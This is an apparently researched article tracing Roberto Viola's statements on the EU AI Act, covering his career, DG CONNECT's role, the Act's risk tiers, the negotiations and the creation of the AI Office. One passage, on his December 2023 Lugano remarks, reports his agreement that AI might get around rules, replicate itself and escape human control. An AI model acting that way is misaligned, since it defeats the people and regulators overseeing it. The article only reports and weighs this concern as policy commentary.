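# Roberto Viola on the EU AI Act: European Parliament appearances, interviews and public posts

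## Viola's office, the AI Act and how Parliament questions the Commission

Roberto Viola is an Italian engineer and civil servant who has been director-general of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, since 2015. The department drafted the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and now helps enforce it. Between 2018 and 2026, Viola spoke about AI rules to members of the European Parliament (MEPs), to journalists, at conferences and online. At the start of that period, the Commission had no AI law planned. Viola later defended the Act, then supported simplifying and delaying parts of it. It is uncertain how far these statements reflect Viola's own opinions, because a director-general speaks for an institution.

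### Career and office

Viola has a doctorate in electronic engineering and a master's degree in business administration. According to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's speaker biography, *Roberto Viola*, he worked at the European Space Agency from 1985 to 1999, rising to head its telecommunication and broadcasting satellite services. He then joined AGCOM, the Italian telecoms and media regulator, which he managed as secretary general from 2005 to 2012. In those years he also chaired the European Regulatory Group, where national telecoms regulators coordinated their work, and the Radio Spectrum Policy Group, which advises the Commission on radio frequencies.

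The Commission hired Viola in 2012 as deputy head of DG CONNECT and promoted him to head from 1 September 2015. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, welcomed the choice and credited him with "the necessary understanding of technology and political experience" (CCIA, 2015). He came to AI legislation as a telecoms regulator, used to writing detailed rules for companies and dealing with the consequences.

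Eleven years is a long time in such a post, since the Commission usually moves its most senior officials after about five. The EU's official directory (Publications Office of the EU, *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*) still listed Viola as director-general in May 2026. On 1 October 2026 a news agency report (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Tlc*) quoted him under the same title at an event on fibre networks. No successor is known, so he very probably still held the post in December 2026, though no source from that month confirms it.

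### What a director-general may say

Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member country, form the College, which takes the European Commission's political decisions together. According to the Commission, a new College takes office every five years, and the departments under it, called directorates-general, develop policy and law and run the funding programmes. A director-general heads one of these departments, directs its staff (DG CONNECT had about 850 in 2025), oversees the drafting of laws before they reach the commissioner, and explains the result to governments, companies and MEPs. The commissioner takes the draft to the College and answers for it politically.

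Since December 2024 Viola's commissioner has been Henna Virkkunen of Finland, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. He previously served under Günther Oettinger, Mariya Gabriel and Thierry Breton, who held the digital portfolio before her, so his political instructions have changed several times.

The European Commission's *Working Methods* (2019) assign political responsibility to the College of commissioners and operational work to the directors-general, and add that "the loyalty of Commission services should be to the College". Directors-general report to an individual commissioner, but their loyalty should be to the College as a whole. The EU's Staff Regulations, the employment law for its officials, protect their freedom of expression on condition that they respect loyalty and impartiality. A director-general who publicly opposed a proposal that the College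 had adopted would be breaking with the Commission as an employer and would be a poor negotiator for it afterwards.

In September 2024, before the new College of Commissioners had formed, Armangau interviewed Viola for the Euronews article *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief* and asked whether new cybersecurity legislation was coming. Viola replied that the review of the existing law was complete and that his department was waiting for the new Commission to assess what needed improving. When asked about his own next career move, he said he first needed to see what the Commission's leadership would look like.

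A director-general still has some freedom in what he says publicly. The College decides on proposals and major policy papers, but MEPs and reporters ask many questions that those decisions don't settle. In answering them, he can choose what to stress, which complaints to concede and how firmly to rule something out. He also knows what his staff are drafting. A change in Viola's wording may therefore come before or after a formal change in the Commission's position, and in either case it reveals little about his private views.

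Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* reports that the current College told each of its members to screen the laws in their field for ways to reduce administrative burdens, and introduced regular meetings at which commissioners review progress with their departments. From then on, simplification was part of the work of DG CONNECT, whose field includes the AI Act.

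DG CONNECT has mixed aims. The European Commission's official description of the department, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, lists enforcing the EU's rules on AI among its tasks, alongside making Europe "a leading continent in AI innovation". The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has both tasks. It is part of DG CONNECT rather than an independent agency, so its head works within the department that Viola runs. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission formed it by restructuring one of DG CONNECT's existing directorates, under Lucilla Sioli.

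### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they might do. Most uses, such as spam filters, attract almost no new duties. At the other end are the bans. The original text prohibited eight practices, which the European Commission's *AI Act* summarises:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
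- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places

Several of these bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person if they meet strict conditions. The AI omnibus, the amendment in force since July 2026, added a ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material.

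High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. One group is AI in products that other EU laws already require an outside body to check for safety, such as many medical devices. The other is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring, border control and parts of policing. A system on the list can avoid the high-risk label if it does only a narrow, preparatory task, but never if it profiles people.

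The Act also imposes lighter duties on transparency. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it.

This scheme does not cover general-purpose AI models, because nobody can predict how a model that writes, translates and programs will be used. Whatever customers later do with the model, the Act requires the company that makes it to document it, give other firms the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Companies that make the most powerful models must also test for "systemic" risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect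 the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties.

Much of the Act's high-risk section depends on documents outside the Act. For example, the law requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to test software against. Harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write, are supposed to provide the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a legal presumption that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a company without them must work out for itself what the law requires and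 persuade a regulator that its interpretation is correct.

The legislators spread the dates of application over three years.

| Date in the original Act | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with almost no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models; deadline for countries to name their supervisors |
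| 2 August 2026 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring; transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine model makers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products; deadline for models already on sale before August 2025 |

This timetable only worked if the standards were ready well before August 2026, and the omnibus has since postponed both high-risk dates. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, whichever is higher, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

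### Who answers for a hiring tool

Suppose a large AI company makes a language model. A small software firm uses it to build a product that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain buys the product to choose its cashiers. All three companies have quite different duties under the Act.

The AI company must meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. Most importantly, it must tell the software firm enough about the model's capabilities and limitations for the firm to meet its own obligations. The AI Office supervises the AI company's compliance.

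Most of the obligations fall on the software firm. Ranking applicants is a listed high-risk use and involves profiling, so no exemption applies. As the "provider" of a high-risk system, the firm must identify and reduce risks, examine its data for bias, make the system keep logs, write instructions, and design the product so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Before selling the tool, the firm must check that it complies, sign a declaration of compliance, and enter the tool in an EU database. For hiring software, the firm does this check itself, without an outside inspector, so a clear standard is even more valuable to it.

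The supermarket chain is the "deployer". It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and workers' representatives that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. If the chain instead set up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, it could become the provider and take on the provider's much longer list of duties. If the tool inferred applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews, it would be banned.

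National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, supervise the software firm and the supermarket. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a March 2026 speech to MEPs, European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski said that several countries gave this role to their data protection authorities. Where countries did not, he said, those authorities keep all their existing powers over the personal data in such a tool. They can also request information from the market surveillance authority. If the employer were an EU institution, Wiewiórowski's own office would be the supervisor. This is a realistic possibility, since employment was one of the two areas with the most potentially high-risk systems when the office surveyed AI use in the EU's own administration.

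If the AI company had built the hiring tool itself on its own model, the AI Office would have powers over the tool as well. Otherwise DG CONNECT's direct authority covers only the model. For everything else, the department writes guidelines and requests standards. MEPs ask Viola whether the high-risk rules will work, but that depends mostly on national authorities and standards bodies.

### How Parliament questions the Commission

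Under the EU treaties, the Commission answers collectively to Parliament. MEPs can force the whole College of Commissioners to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure, but they cannot dismiss a director-general. They address formal written questions to the Commission, and a commissioner signs the reply. Commissioners also report in writing. For example, the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* announces Virkkunen's annual progress report.

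Officials mostly appear before committees, which do the detailed work on laws. In a typical session, called an "exchange of views", the official makes an opening statement, MEPs from the different political groups ask questions for a minute or two each, and the official then answers several questions together. This lets the official dwell on the easy questions and pass quickly over an awkward one. Committees also hold hearings, where invited experts give evidence on a chosen subject. In both cases the committee sets the agenda, MEPs from every group can attend, and there is normally a public recording.

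Three committees matter for AI: IMCO (internal market and consumer protection), LIBE (civil liberties, justice and home affairs) and ITRE (industry, research and energy). IMCO and LIBE shared responsibility for the AI Act. IMCO's claim was that the Act is in form a product safety law, which lets a company sell the same system across the EU under one set of rules. LIBE's claim rested on the provisions on facial recognition, predictive policing and migration. Parliament's rules allow two committees to share a law when neither has the clearly stronger claim, and each supplied a lead negotiator: Brando Benifei for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache for LIBE. ITRE gave only an opinion on the Act, but it deals with DG CONNECT often because it covers telecoms, computing infrastructure and research. Its members tend to ask whether European companies can compete.

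After the Act passed, IMCO and LIBE set up a joint working group to follow its implementation and enforcement. The group collects information from those who have to apply the Act. It cannot amend the law or vote on proposals, which is left to the full committees and Parliament as a whole. Wiewiórowski's speech to the group was mostly about practical steps. His office had created a separate AI unit, started a pilot scheme for testing systems under supervision, and asked EU institutions to look for banned practices, and the institutions reported none.

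"Speaking at the European Parliament" can describe either a committee appearance or a conference in the Parliament's building, but only the committee appearance is parliamentary scrutiny of the Commission. An MEP, a political group or an outside organisation with an MEP as host can arrange a conference in a Parliament meeting room. The organisers choose the subject, the speakers and often the audience. MEPs may well attend and may ask hard questions, but the guest is not accounting to a committee, and there may be no official record of the answers. Viola's remarks at a conference can be just as informative as those he makes in committee, and perhaps franker.

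## From no planned law to a proposed AI Act, 2018 to 2023

On 16 May 2018 Viola told Parliament's industry committee, ITRE, that DG CONNECT planned no legislation on artificial intelligence before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019. The Commission had published an AI strategy three weeks earlier, and MEPs wanted to know what would follow. Petitjean's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs* reports that Viola's opening statement covered data, online platforms and the EU budget after 2020, including Digital Europe, a new funding programme with AI as one of its five areas.

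When MEPs turned to the AI strategy, Viola explained "regulatory sandboxes", schemes in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. He said these would help a local regulator to "bypass temporary legal obligations in order to facilitate innovation", presumably meaning that the regulator could lift obligations for a time. This was the only legal tool he is on record as discussing that day, and it was a way of relaxing rules. Angelika Niebler, a German centre-right MEP, objected that he had taken no position and that the strategy "contains a lot of evidence". Petitjean wrote in French, where *évidences* are truisms, so Niebler probably meant that the strategy stated the obvious.

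Viola's answer was about timing and did not rule out a separate law for AI. With European elections due in May 2019, there was little time to pass one. In October 2018, in an interview for a technology website, *On the Future of AI in Europe. Interview with Roberto Viola*, Zicari (2018) asked him directly whether the development of AI needed regulation. Viola replied that the Commission was monitoring developments and would review existing law "if necessary". He called the EU's framework "strong and balanced", and pointed to its rules on product safety, liability, network security and personal data.

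Zicari also suggested to Viola that professional codes of ethics do little to change behaviour. Viola said self-regulation could be "a first stage", but that public authorities had to make sure the law was fit for purpose. Outside experts were drafting ethics guidelines, and the Commission was checking whether its safety and liability laws needed changes. He was already concerned that an algorithm trained on skewed data might discriminate against people applying for loans or jobs. Both uses are now on the Act's high-risk list, but in 2018 he expected guidelines, and perhaps amendments to older laws, to deal with these harms.

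Much of the interview was about money. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to total €20 billion from 2018 to 2020 and then average €20 billion a year. Viola thought the biggest challenge was getting organisations outside the technology sector to use AI at all. Parliament had similar priorities. In its February 2019 resolution, *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, MEPs wanted public support concentrated on sectors where European industry could lead, and asked the Commission to keep re-evaluating existing legislation.

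### A promise of rules within 100 days

In June 2019 the Commission's expert group recommended that the EU consider new regulation to "ensure adequate protection from adverse impacts". Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* lists biometric recognition and AI profiles of children among the possible subjects of such regulation. In July Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president-elect, promised to regulate AI within 100 days of taking office.

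The promise mattered more because a president sets the work of the whole Commission, whereas an expert group can only recommend. Staff were soon circulating ideas along the same lines. One leaked paper suggested "clear and simple EU-wide rules" for goods and services that use AI, though Commission sources told Science|Business (*Commission staff ‘brainstorm’ new ideas for incoming leadership*, 2019) that this was internal brainstorming which senior staff had not endorsed.

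Viola met the newly elected and re-elected MEPs on 4 September 2019. Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola announces forthcoming publication of guidelines on Audiovisual Directive* reports that he gave no details of either the planned law on digital services or the AI regulation that von der Leyen had announced. It would have been hard for him to give any, since the new College had not taken office.

His department was nevertheless preparing. A DG CONNECT briefing book for two incoming commissioners, Margrethe Vestager and Sylvie Goulard, leaked that autumn. According to Eurosmart's *DG CONNECT's digital priorities addressed to Commissioners-elect Margarethe Vestager and Sylvie Goulard*, it listed a regulatory framework for AI among the proposals for the first 100 days. The framework would take inspiration from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and leave existing consumer protection and product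 safety rules in place. The briefing is weak evidence that DG CONNECT had wanted a law all along, because it followed von der Leyen's written instructions to her commissioners and the department may only have been carrying them out.

Viola's remarks in these months remained general. On 24 September 2019 he gave a lunchtime speech to the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, a business group. According to the summary in AmCham EU's *September Plenary* (2019), he discussed transatlantic cooperation and the use of AI in farming, climate policy and healthcare. The panel before his speech discussed the 100-day promise, but the summary includes no comment from him on it. Early in 2020 he told Innovation News Network that the Commission would present its ideas "in the coming weeks" on how to "boost" AI, including the investment needed. He did not mention regulation there.

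Some observers doubted that much regulation was coming. In autumn 2019, Agence Europe reported rumours that the initiative would be "relatively hollow" and quoted a DG CONNECT document that focused on research and infrastructure. In February 2020, on day 80, the Commission published a white paper, which sets out policy options for consultation and has no legal force. Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, complained in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* that the white paper "forgets regulation" and did not take the risks seriously. The criticism was harsh, since the white paper did propose rules, but the Commission took another 14 months to turn them into a bill.

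### The case for the proposal, April 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Nine days later, Sioli and Viola (2021) made the case for it in *European Commission*, an article for the Italian website Agenda Digitale. Lucilla Sioli, who would later lead the AI Office, was then DG CONNECT's director for AI and digital industry. The article switches between "we" and "I" without identifying who "I" is, so its argument has to be attributed to both.

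Sioli and Viola begin by calling "excellence and trust" two pillars of the regulation. The phrase came from the white paper, where, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, "excellence" meant research funding, skills and partnerships with companies, and "trust" meant regulation. By those definitions, the bill was only the trust half, and the excellence half was a set of funding measures that they put at about €1 billion a year.

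They connect the two with the economic argument that rules make people trust digital technology, and that people who trust it will want more of it. They add that a startup following the EU's principles will gain an advantage over its international competitors. The article gives no evidence for either claim. The second is shakier, because it holds only if customers abroad care about compliance with EU rules or if their own governments adopt similar ones. Sioli and Viola hoped other governments would do so. They mention steps by Canada, Australia and New Zealand, informal talks with the United States, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which they compare to the UN climate conferences.

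Sioli and Viola argue that sorting AI by risk leaves most developers alone. The bill would ban only applications "incompatible with a civil, democratic society". Systems that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights would need a CE mark, the label that already shows that a toy or a medical device meets EU requirements. They estimate that these rules would affect less than 10% of current AI applications, but don't explain how they reached that figure. Those systems would have to meet only five requirements, which they do not list. They say the list of high-risk uses would help developers check whether the rules applied to them, and they expected Parliament and the member countries to change the list.

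They made the scheme sound stricter than it was by writing that regulated applications should have "a third party control". For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the bill let companies check their own systems.

Sioli and Viola thought that readers had missed the hardest part of the drafting, which was fitting the bill to the EU's existing product safety laws. This took several months. Some of those laws, such as the ones for cars and aircraft, set detailed technical rules. Others, such as the one for medical devices, state general principles and leave the technical solution to standards or to the manufacturer. The drafters treated the two groups differently. The new rules would apply directly to AI that was essential to the safety of a medical device, but would apply to such AI in a car only once the Commission had revised the car regulations. This avoided giving manufacturers two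 conflicting sets of rules, but it postponed the AI rules for cars and aircraft.

They again rely on existing law to answer the charge that the bill failed to prohibit mass surveillance, calling it "incorrect" because many national constitutions and the GDPR already prohibit such surveillance. The answer is partly fair, since a new law doesn't have to repeat an old ban. But the GDPR mostly does not cover police work, which comes under a separate data protection directive, and the critics worried most about police surveillance.

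The two officials present the bill's facial recognition rules as a compromise between people who wanted more AI for security and civil rights groups that wanted a complete ban. Police could not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for serious crimes and dangers, and each country could tighten the exceptions. Any permitted use would count as high-risk. The ban would cover only real-time use, so it would not apply to a police force that ran the previous day's footage through the same software. The article doesn't discuss that case. It also argues that people should pay more attention to the cameras already installed in airports, since little is known about who makes them and where the data goes.

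They respond to the worry that technology would overtake the law by saying they had written it as a "progressive release medicine". The regulation would set lasting principles, and standards would supply the details over the following months and years. They do not consider what would happen if the standards came late.

Two other gaps in the article became important in the negotiations. It barely mentions the people on whom a high-risk system is used, except to note that a separate liability law would probably follow. It also assumes that every AI system has a purpose someone can look up on a list.

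### The negotiations and ChatGPT, 2021 to 2023

MEPs took up the first gap early. When IMCO and LIBE debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, Brando Benifei, IMCO's lead negotiator, called for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone used a high-risk system. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* quotes him as calling this "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal". The article does not mention Viola.

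There is no known record of Viola answering questions on the proposal before IMCO, LIBE or AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI, from 2021 to 2023. Nor is there a known interview about it with Politico Europe, Euractiv or Science|Business from those years. He may well have appeared before a committee, since the press covers only some committee meetings, but what he told MEPs during the negotiations is unknown.

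ChatGPT's release in November 2022 exposed the second gap. The Commission's 108-page proposal had used the word "chatbot" only once, and The Japan Times (2023) described MEPs "racing" by mid-April 2023 to add rules for AI that generates text and images. The member countries then split over what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, known at the time as foundation models. France, Germany and Italy opposed a plan for tiered duties on these models, and the talks were in deadlock, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. The Commission sided with Parliament in wanting firmer rules than France and Germany did, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, announced a political agreement on 8 December, after a final 37-hour round of talks.

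Viola spoke about the result ten days later in Lugano, Switzerland, where the Möbius Foundation gave him a prize for AI in the service of society. He answered eight questions he had received in advance, and then several from the audience. There are two accounts in Italian: a summary in Fondazione Möbius' *Come regolamentare l’intelligenza artificiale (IA) a beneficio della società* (2023), and a newspaper report, laRegione's *Intelligenza artificiale all’europea* (2023). Neither is a transcript and they differ on details, so they are more reliable for the gist of his answers than for the wording. Viola compared AI to an earlier technology whose speed had alarmed people, which was the motor vehicle of the 1920s in the foundation's summary and the railway in the newspaper. The summary also leaves the member countries' Council out of its description of EU lawmaking, a mistake Viola is unlikely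 to have made.

He sounded much less sure of fixed rules than the 2021 article had. Asked about next steps, he said Europe needed an observatory because it was hard to set rules in advance for machines that, for the first time, seemed able to surpass their creators. The risks he named were chatbots that invent facts and websites, AI that spreads malware, and AI that teaches people to make biological weapons. He said regulators had to deal with both the accuracy of answers and dangerous uses. Only some of these problems depend on whether a system's purpose is on a list.

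A member of the audience asked whether AI would keep evolving and get around the rules. Viola agreed that it would, and added that it might learn to replicate itself and escape human control. He then compared the problem to cybersecurity and said that a vigilant community and a committee of experts could catch whatever happened. That is little reassurance against the danger he had just described, since the Act's expert panel did not exist yet and he gave no reason to think it would notice such a system in time or be able to stop it.

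Viola was also asked about the secrecy of training data. He replied that the regulation would oblige companies to disclose which texts they had trained a system on and where the data came from, so that copyright holders could assert their rights. The Act delivered less than this, only a public summary. LaRegione's comparison to a list of ingredients without the recipe is closer to what the Act delivered. Viola also expected an "economy of prompts", in which people would build businesses on top of AI models much as developers had built apps for smartphones, and he thought they would do better if they knew how the models had been trained.

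Viola blamed the pursuit of profit for much of what had gone wrong online. The internet was supposed to be a universal library, he said, until some "intelligent kids from California" thought of making money from it, and algorithms came to favour fake news. He said public rules were needed to counter this. He also said companies that sold in Europe had to follow European rules, and he saw no sense in their protests. He hoped the AI Act would become a world standard, as the GDPR had. LaRegione's reporter was less confident, and noted the Act's exemption for national security and its many exceptions for serious crimes, in a union where some governments are "imperfect democracies".

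Asked about business opportunities, Viola talked about Europe's weak productivity, which the Commission had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to study. He conceded that Europe regulated finance and data more tightly than the rest of the world, and that this was also a burden that made quick solutions difficult. Europe might have to find a compromise between solid rules and a sustainable economy, he said. He was speaking of European regulation in general, and he still thought AI might help reverse the decline.

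## Defending the Act and building the AI Office, 2024

### Five lessons for Australia

Five weeks after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Viola explained it to readers in Australia, whose government was starting to work out its own rules. *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2024), which he wrote alone, appeared on 15 January on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. Open Forum, another Australian site, republished it the next day as *Regulating AI*.

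Viola wrote that democracies have a duty to reduce the risks of AI "without standing in the way of the many benefits". The benefits he meant were medical treatment tailored to the patient, safer roads, better harvests with less pesticide, and less wasted energy. The risks were opaque systems, manipulation, and people who use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. The article omits his warning in Lugano a month earlier that AI might escape human control, perhaps because it was a prepared case for the law rather than an answer to an audience question.

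The case depends on trust. According to laRegione, Viola had summed up the regulation's purpose in Lugano as getting people to accept AI. Few people mind an algorithm that improves the photos on their phone, but they have good reason to mind one that works out their religion or sexual orientation from those photos. For an Australian audience, he cited surveys in which many people did not fully trust AI. The one he linked to was a survey of attitudes to privacy from 2020, before ChatGPT. It may well show that people were wary, but he also assumed that regulation would make them less wary, and he offered no evidence for that.

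He drew five lessons from the EU's experience. Developers should have to make AI systems safe before anyone uses them. Rules should govern uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and should be strict only where the risk is high. Enforcement should be "effective but not burdensome", and developers should be accountable for the harm their systems cause.

Most of this is a fair summary of the Act, but Viola overstated one part when he wrote that "arbitrary 'black box' decisions are unacceptable". The Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them, but it does not ban models whose inner workings nobody can trace.

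Two of the lessons are also in tension. Viola claimed that rules about uses are "future-proof" because uses change more slowly than technology, but he then asked for "specific attention" to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The Act's duties for these models apply to the technology, however it is used. The exception is sensible, but MEPs had to start adding it only two years after the Commission's proposal, so rules about uses had not proved very future-proof.

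The lesson on liability relied on laws that the EU had not yet passed. The EU adopted a revised product liability law later in 2024, but in 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability. Viola ended by arguing that international principles were not enough and that like-minded countries needed binding rules.

### Talks in Munich, Brussels and Trento

Viola made the case for the Act at several conferences in 2024, though most of these appearances are thinly documented. DLD (2024), which organises a technology conference in Munich, lists a January talk by him on regulating AI, but no written account of his argument is known. On 20 February he met members of the European Internet Forum, chaired by the Spanish MEP Pilar del Castillo, for a hosted discussion rather than a committee hearing. According to the forum's summary, *Exchange with Roberto Viola, Director General, DG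 CNECT, European Commission*, he said that people should develop and use AI as a common good that benefits every part of society. The summary includes no questions from MEPs.

The fullest accounts come from Trento, where Viola spoke on two panels at the Festival of Economics on 24 May, three days after EU ministers gave the Act their final approval. On one panel he said that the law protected businesses as well as citizens, because it stopped 27 countries from each writing their own rules. This is probably the best argument for the Act from a company's point of view, but it is weakened by the fact that national authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules and may interpret them differently. Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Dalla definizione normativa agli investimenti di scala* (2024) also reports him as saying that the risk-based approach had won over the Council of Europe and the United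 Nations.

The other panel started from *Il codice del futuro*, a book Viola had written with the journalist Luca De Biase, who moderated. Viola said that a culture of safety and transparency was the key to European technology. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *The Future of the AI in Europe with the AI Act* (2024) paraphrases him as saying that AI "made in Europe" is safe, certified and based on expertise comparable to that of the big international players. "Certified" was premature, since nothing could be certified under the Act until it was in force. As for comparable expertise, all three models he had named for Australian readers came from American companies.

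None of the speakers in either account opposed the Act, but several thought regulation was the easier part of the job. Ferruccio Resta, president of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, said the law must not hold back innovation and that Europe had to invest heavily in a few ambitious projects. On the first panel, Giuliano Noci of the Politecnico di Milano also called for concentrated investment on a larger scale.

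### Why the AI Office went to DG CONNECT

Parliament had wanted the EU to supervise part of the Act instead of leaving all supervision to the member states. The Commission offered to house the new AI Office, and Viola explained why at a Brussels conference held by Digitaleurope, a technology industry association. Greenacre (2024) reported his explanation in the Science|Business article *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*.

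Viola's main reason was that DG CONNECT already had people who could do related work. Its teams were enforcing the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other harms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their power. He said those teams had "plenty of experts in algorithms" and that the department also had a supercomputing branch. The argument is a good one, because such experts are scarce and some of the companies under these laws, such as Google and Meta, also make general-purpose AI models.

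The Office would also promote European AI. Viola defended the double role as a need "to always look at the two sides of the coin". Startups were already using the EU's supercomputers, he said, and he wanted large companies to join them. His department would thus be encouraging some AI developers to use these computers while supervising their models. He also planned to test generative AI in fields such as genomics, climate modelling and pharmaceuticals.

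Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations think tank, objected to this arrangement in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They questioned whether one organisation should handle innovation, safety and regulation when those aims often conflict. They suggested that the Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution, a "CERN for AI". Viola's argument about shared expertise does not address their objection, because it justifies placing AI supervisors near platform supervisors but not placing either near the people who fund AI.

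Industry had a different complaint. *AI, MedTech or energy* (2024), a report by the Czech association AAVIT, describes compliance as a huge cost that pushes companies to spend money on lawyers instead of developers. The report covers Digitaleurope's flagship conference of 21 February, which was very probably the same event, and leaves open whether the AI Act would be an opportunity or an obstacle.

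### Money, staff and the top post

Member states had started asking about the Office weeks before Viola's speech. Kroet's *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* describes a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats, based on the minutes. The Commission planned to pay for the Office by moving money within the Digital Europe programme. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how it would redistribute the funds and whether the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that the EU's long-term budget, which runs to 2027, had no extra money for the Office. France objected to the timing because governments had not yet approved the text of the Act.

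The January plan was for about 100 staff, with 80 recruits and 20 people from within the Commission. When the Commission formally launched the Office on 29 May, the number was 140. Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, reported that some 80 of the 140 had yet to be recruited, the same number as in January. The extra 40 seem to have been existing staff moved into the Office by the restructuring, so the increase may not have been a reply to the worried governments. A year later, Euronews (2025) put the number of full-time posts at 100, with a target of 140 by the end of 2025. The Office had passed 140 by 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

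The choice of a head for the AI Office caused more open irritation. In March the Commission said it would begin the selection only after the Act's final approval. Until then, two policy units in DG CONNECT would do the Office's work, as Kroet reported in *Commission to look for head of AI Office* (2024). Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, and Lucilla Sioli, Viola's co-author in 2021, were already being mentioned for the post.

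On 11 April, three MEPs from the Green, liberal and centre-right groups sent the Commission a priority question, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024). They wanted an international expert as director who could withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts", and asked whether candidates would appear at public hearings in Parliament. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* adds that the Commission had identified 64 things for the Office to deliver, and that people were worried about its small budget and the workload of its existing staff. A photo caption in Table.Media in mid-May described Viola as refusing to comment on the selection.

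On 23 May, *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* (Kroet, 2024) cited EU officials who thought the decision might take months, but the Commission named Sioli six days later. She knew the Act as well as anyone, but she had been an EU official for 27 years and was not the outside expert the three MEPs had described. There is no sign that Parliament held a hearing first. No reliable report quotes a LinkedIn or X post by Viola about the Act's adoption or the Office's launch, so the evidence for his views in these months comes from interviews, articles and reports.

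The Office had five units and posts for two advisers. By mid-June the Commission had filled all but two of the senior posts, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). More than 100 days into the Office's existence, Petropoulos and Reddel complained that it still had no head of its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, the posts that most needed technical knowledge. They feared that the Commission would appoint the adviser from its own staff, where they thought it very unlikely to find a leading AI scientist. They pointed out that the British and American safety institutes had already hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

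### The warning about access to models

In *EU's AI office taking shape but it faces challenges*, a 1 May article for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2024) reported that Viola expected the Office to grow to 150 staff over time and to be "quite an office". Viola also warned that developers might become unwilling to share their models with regulators around the world, not only in Brussels.

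He had been in London the day before, in conversation with Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords. Aspen Institute UK's *The EU's Approach to AI* (2024) describes an invitation-only event for industry experts at Europe House. Hersey may have been reporting on this event, but the only evidence is the dates. The EU's own announcement, EEAS's *The EU's approach to artificial intelligence centres on excellence and trust*, gives general-purpose AI as an example of "medium risk" technology with transparency duties. It omits the stricter duties for the most powerful models, which regulators most need to inspect.

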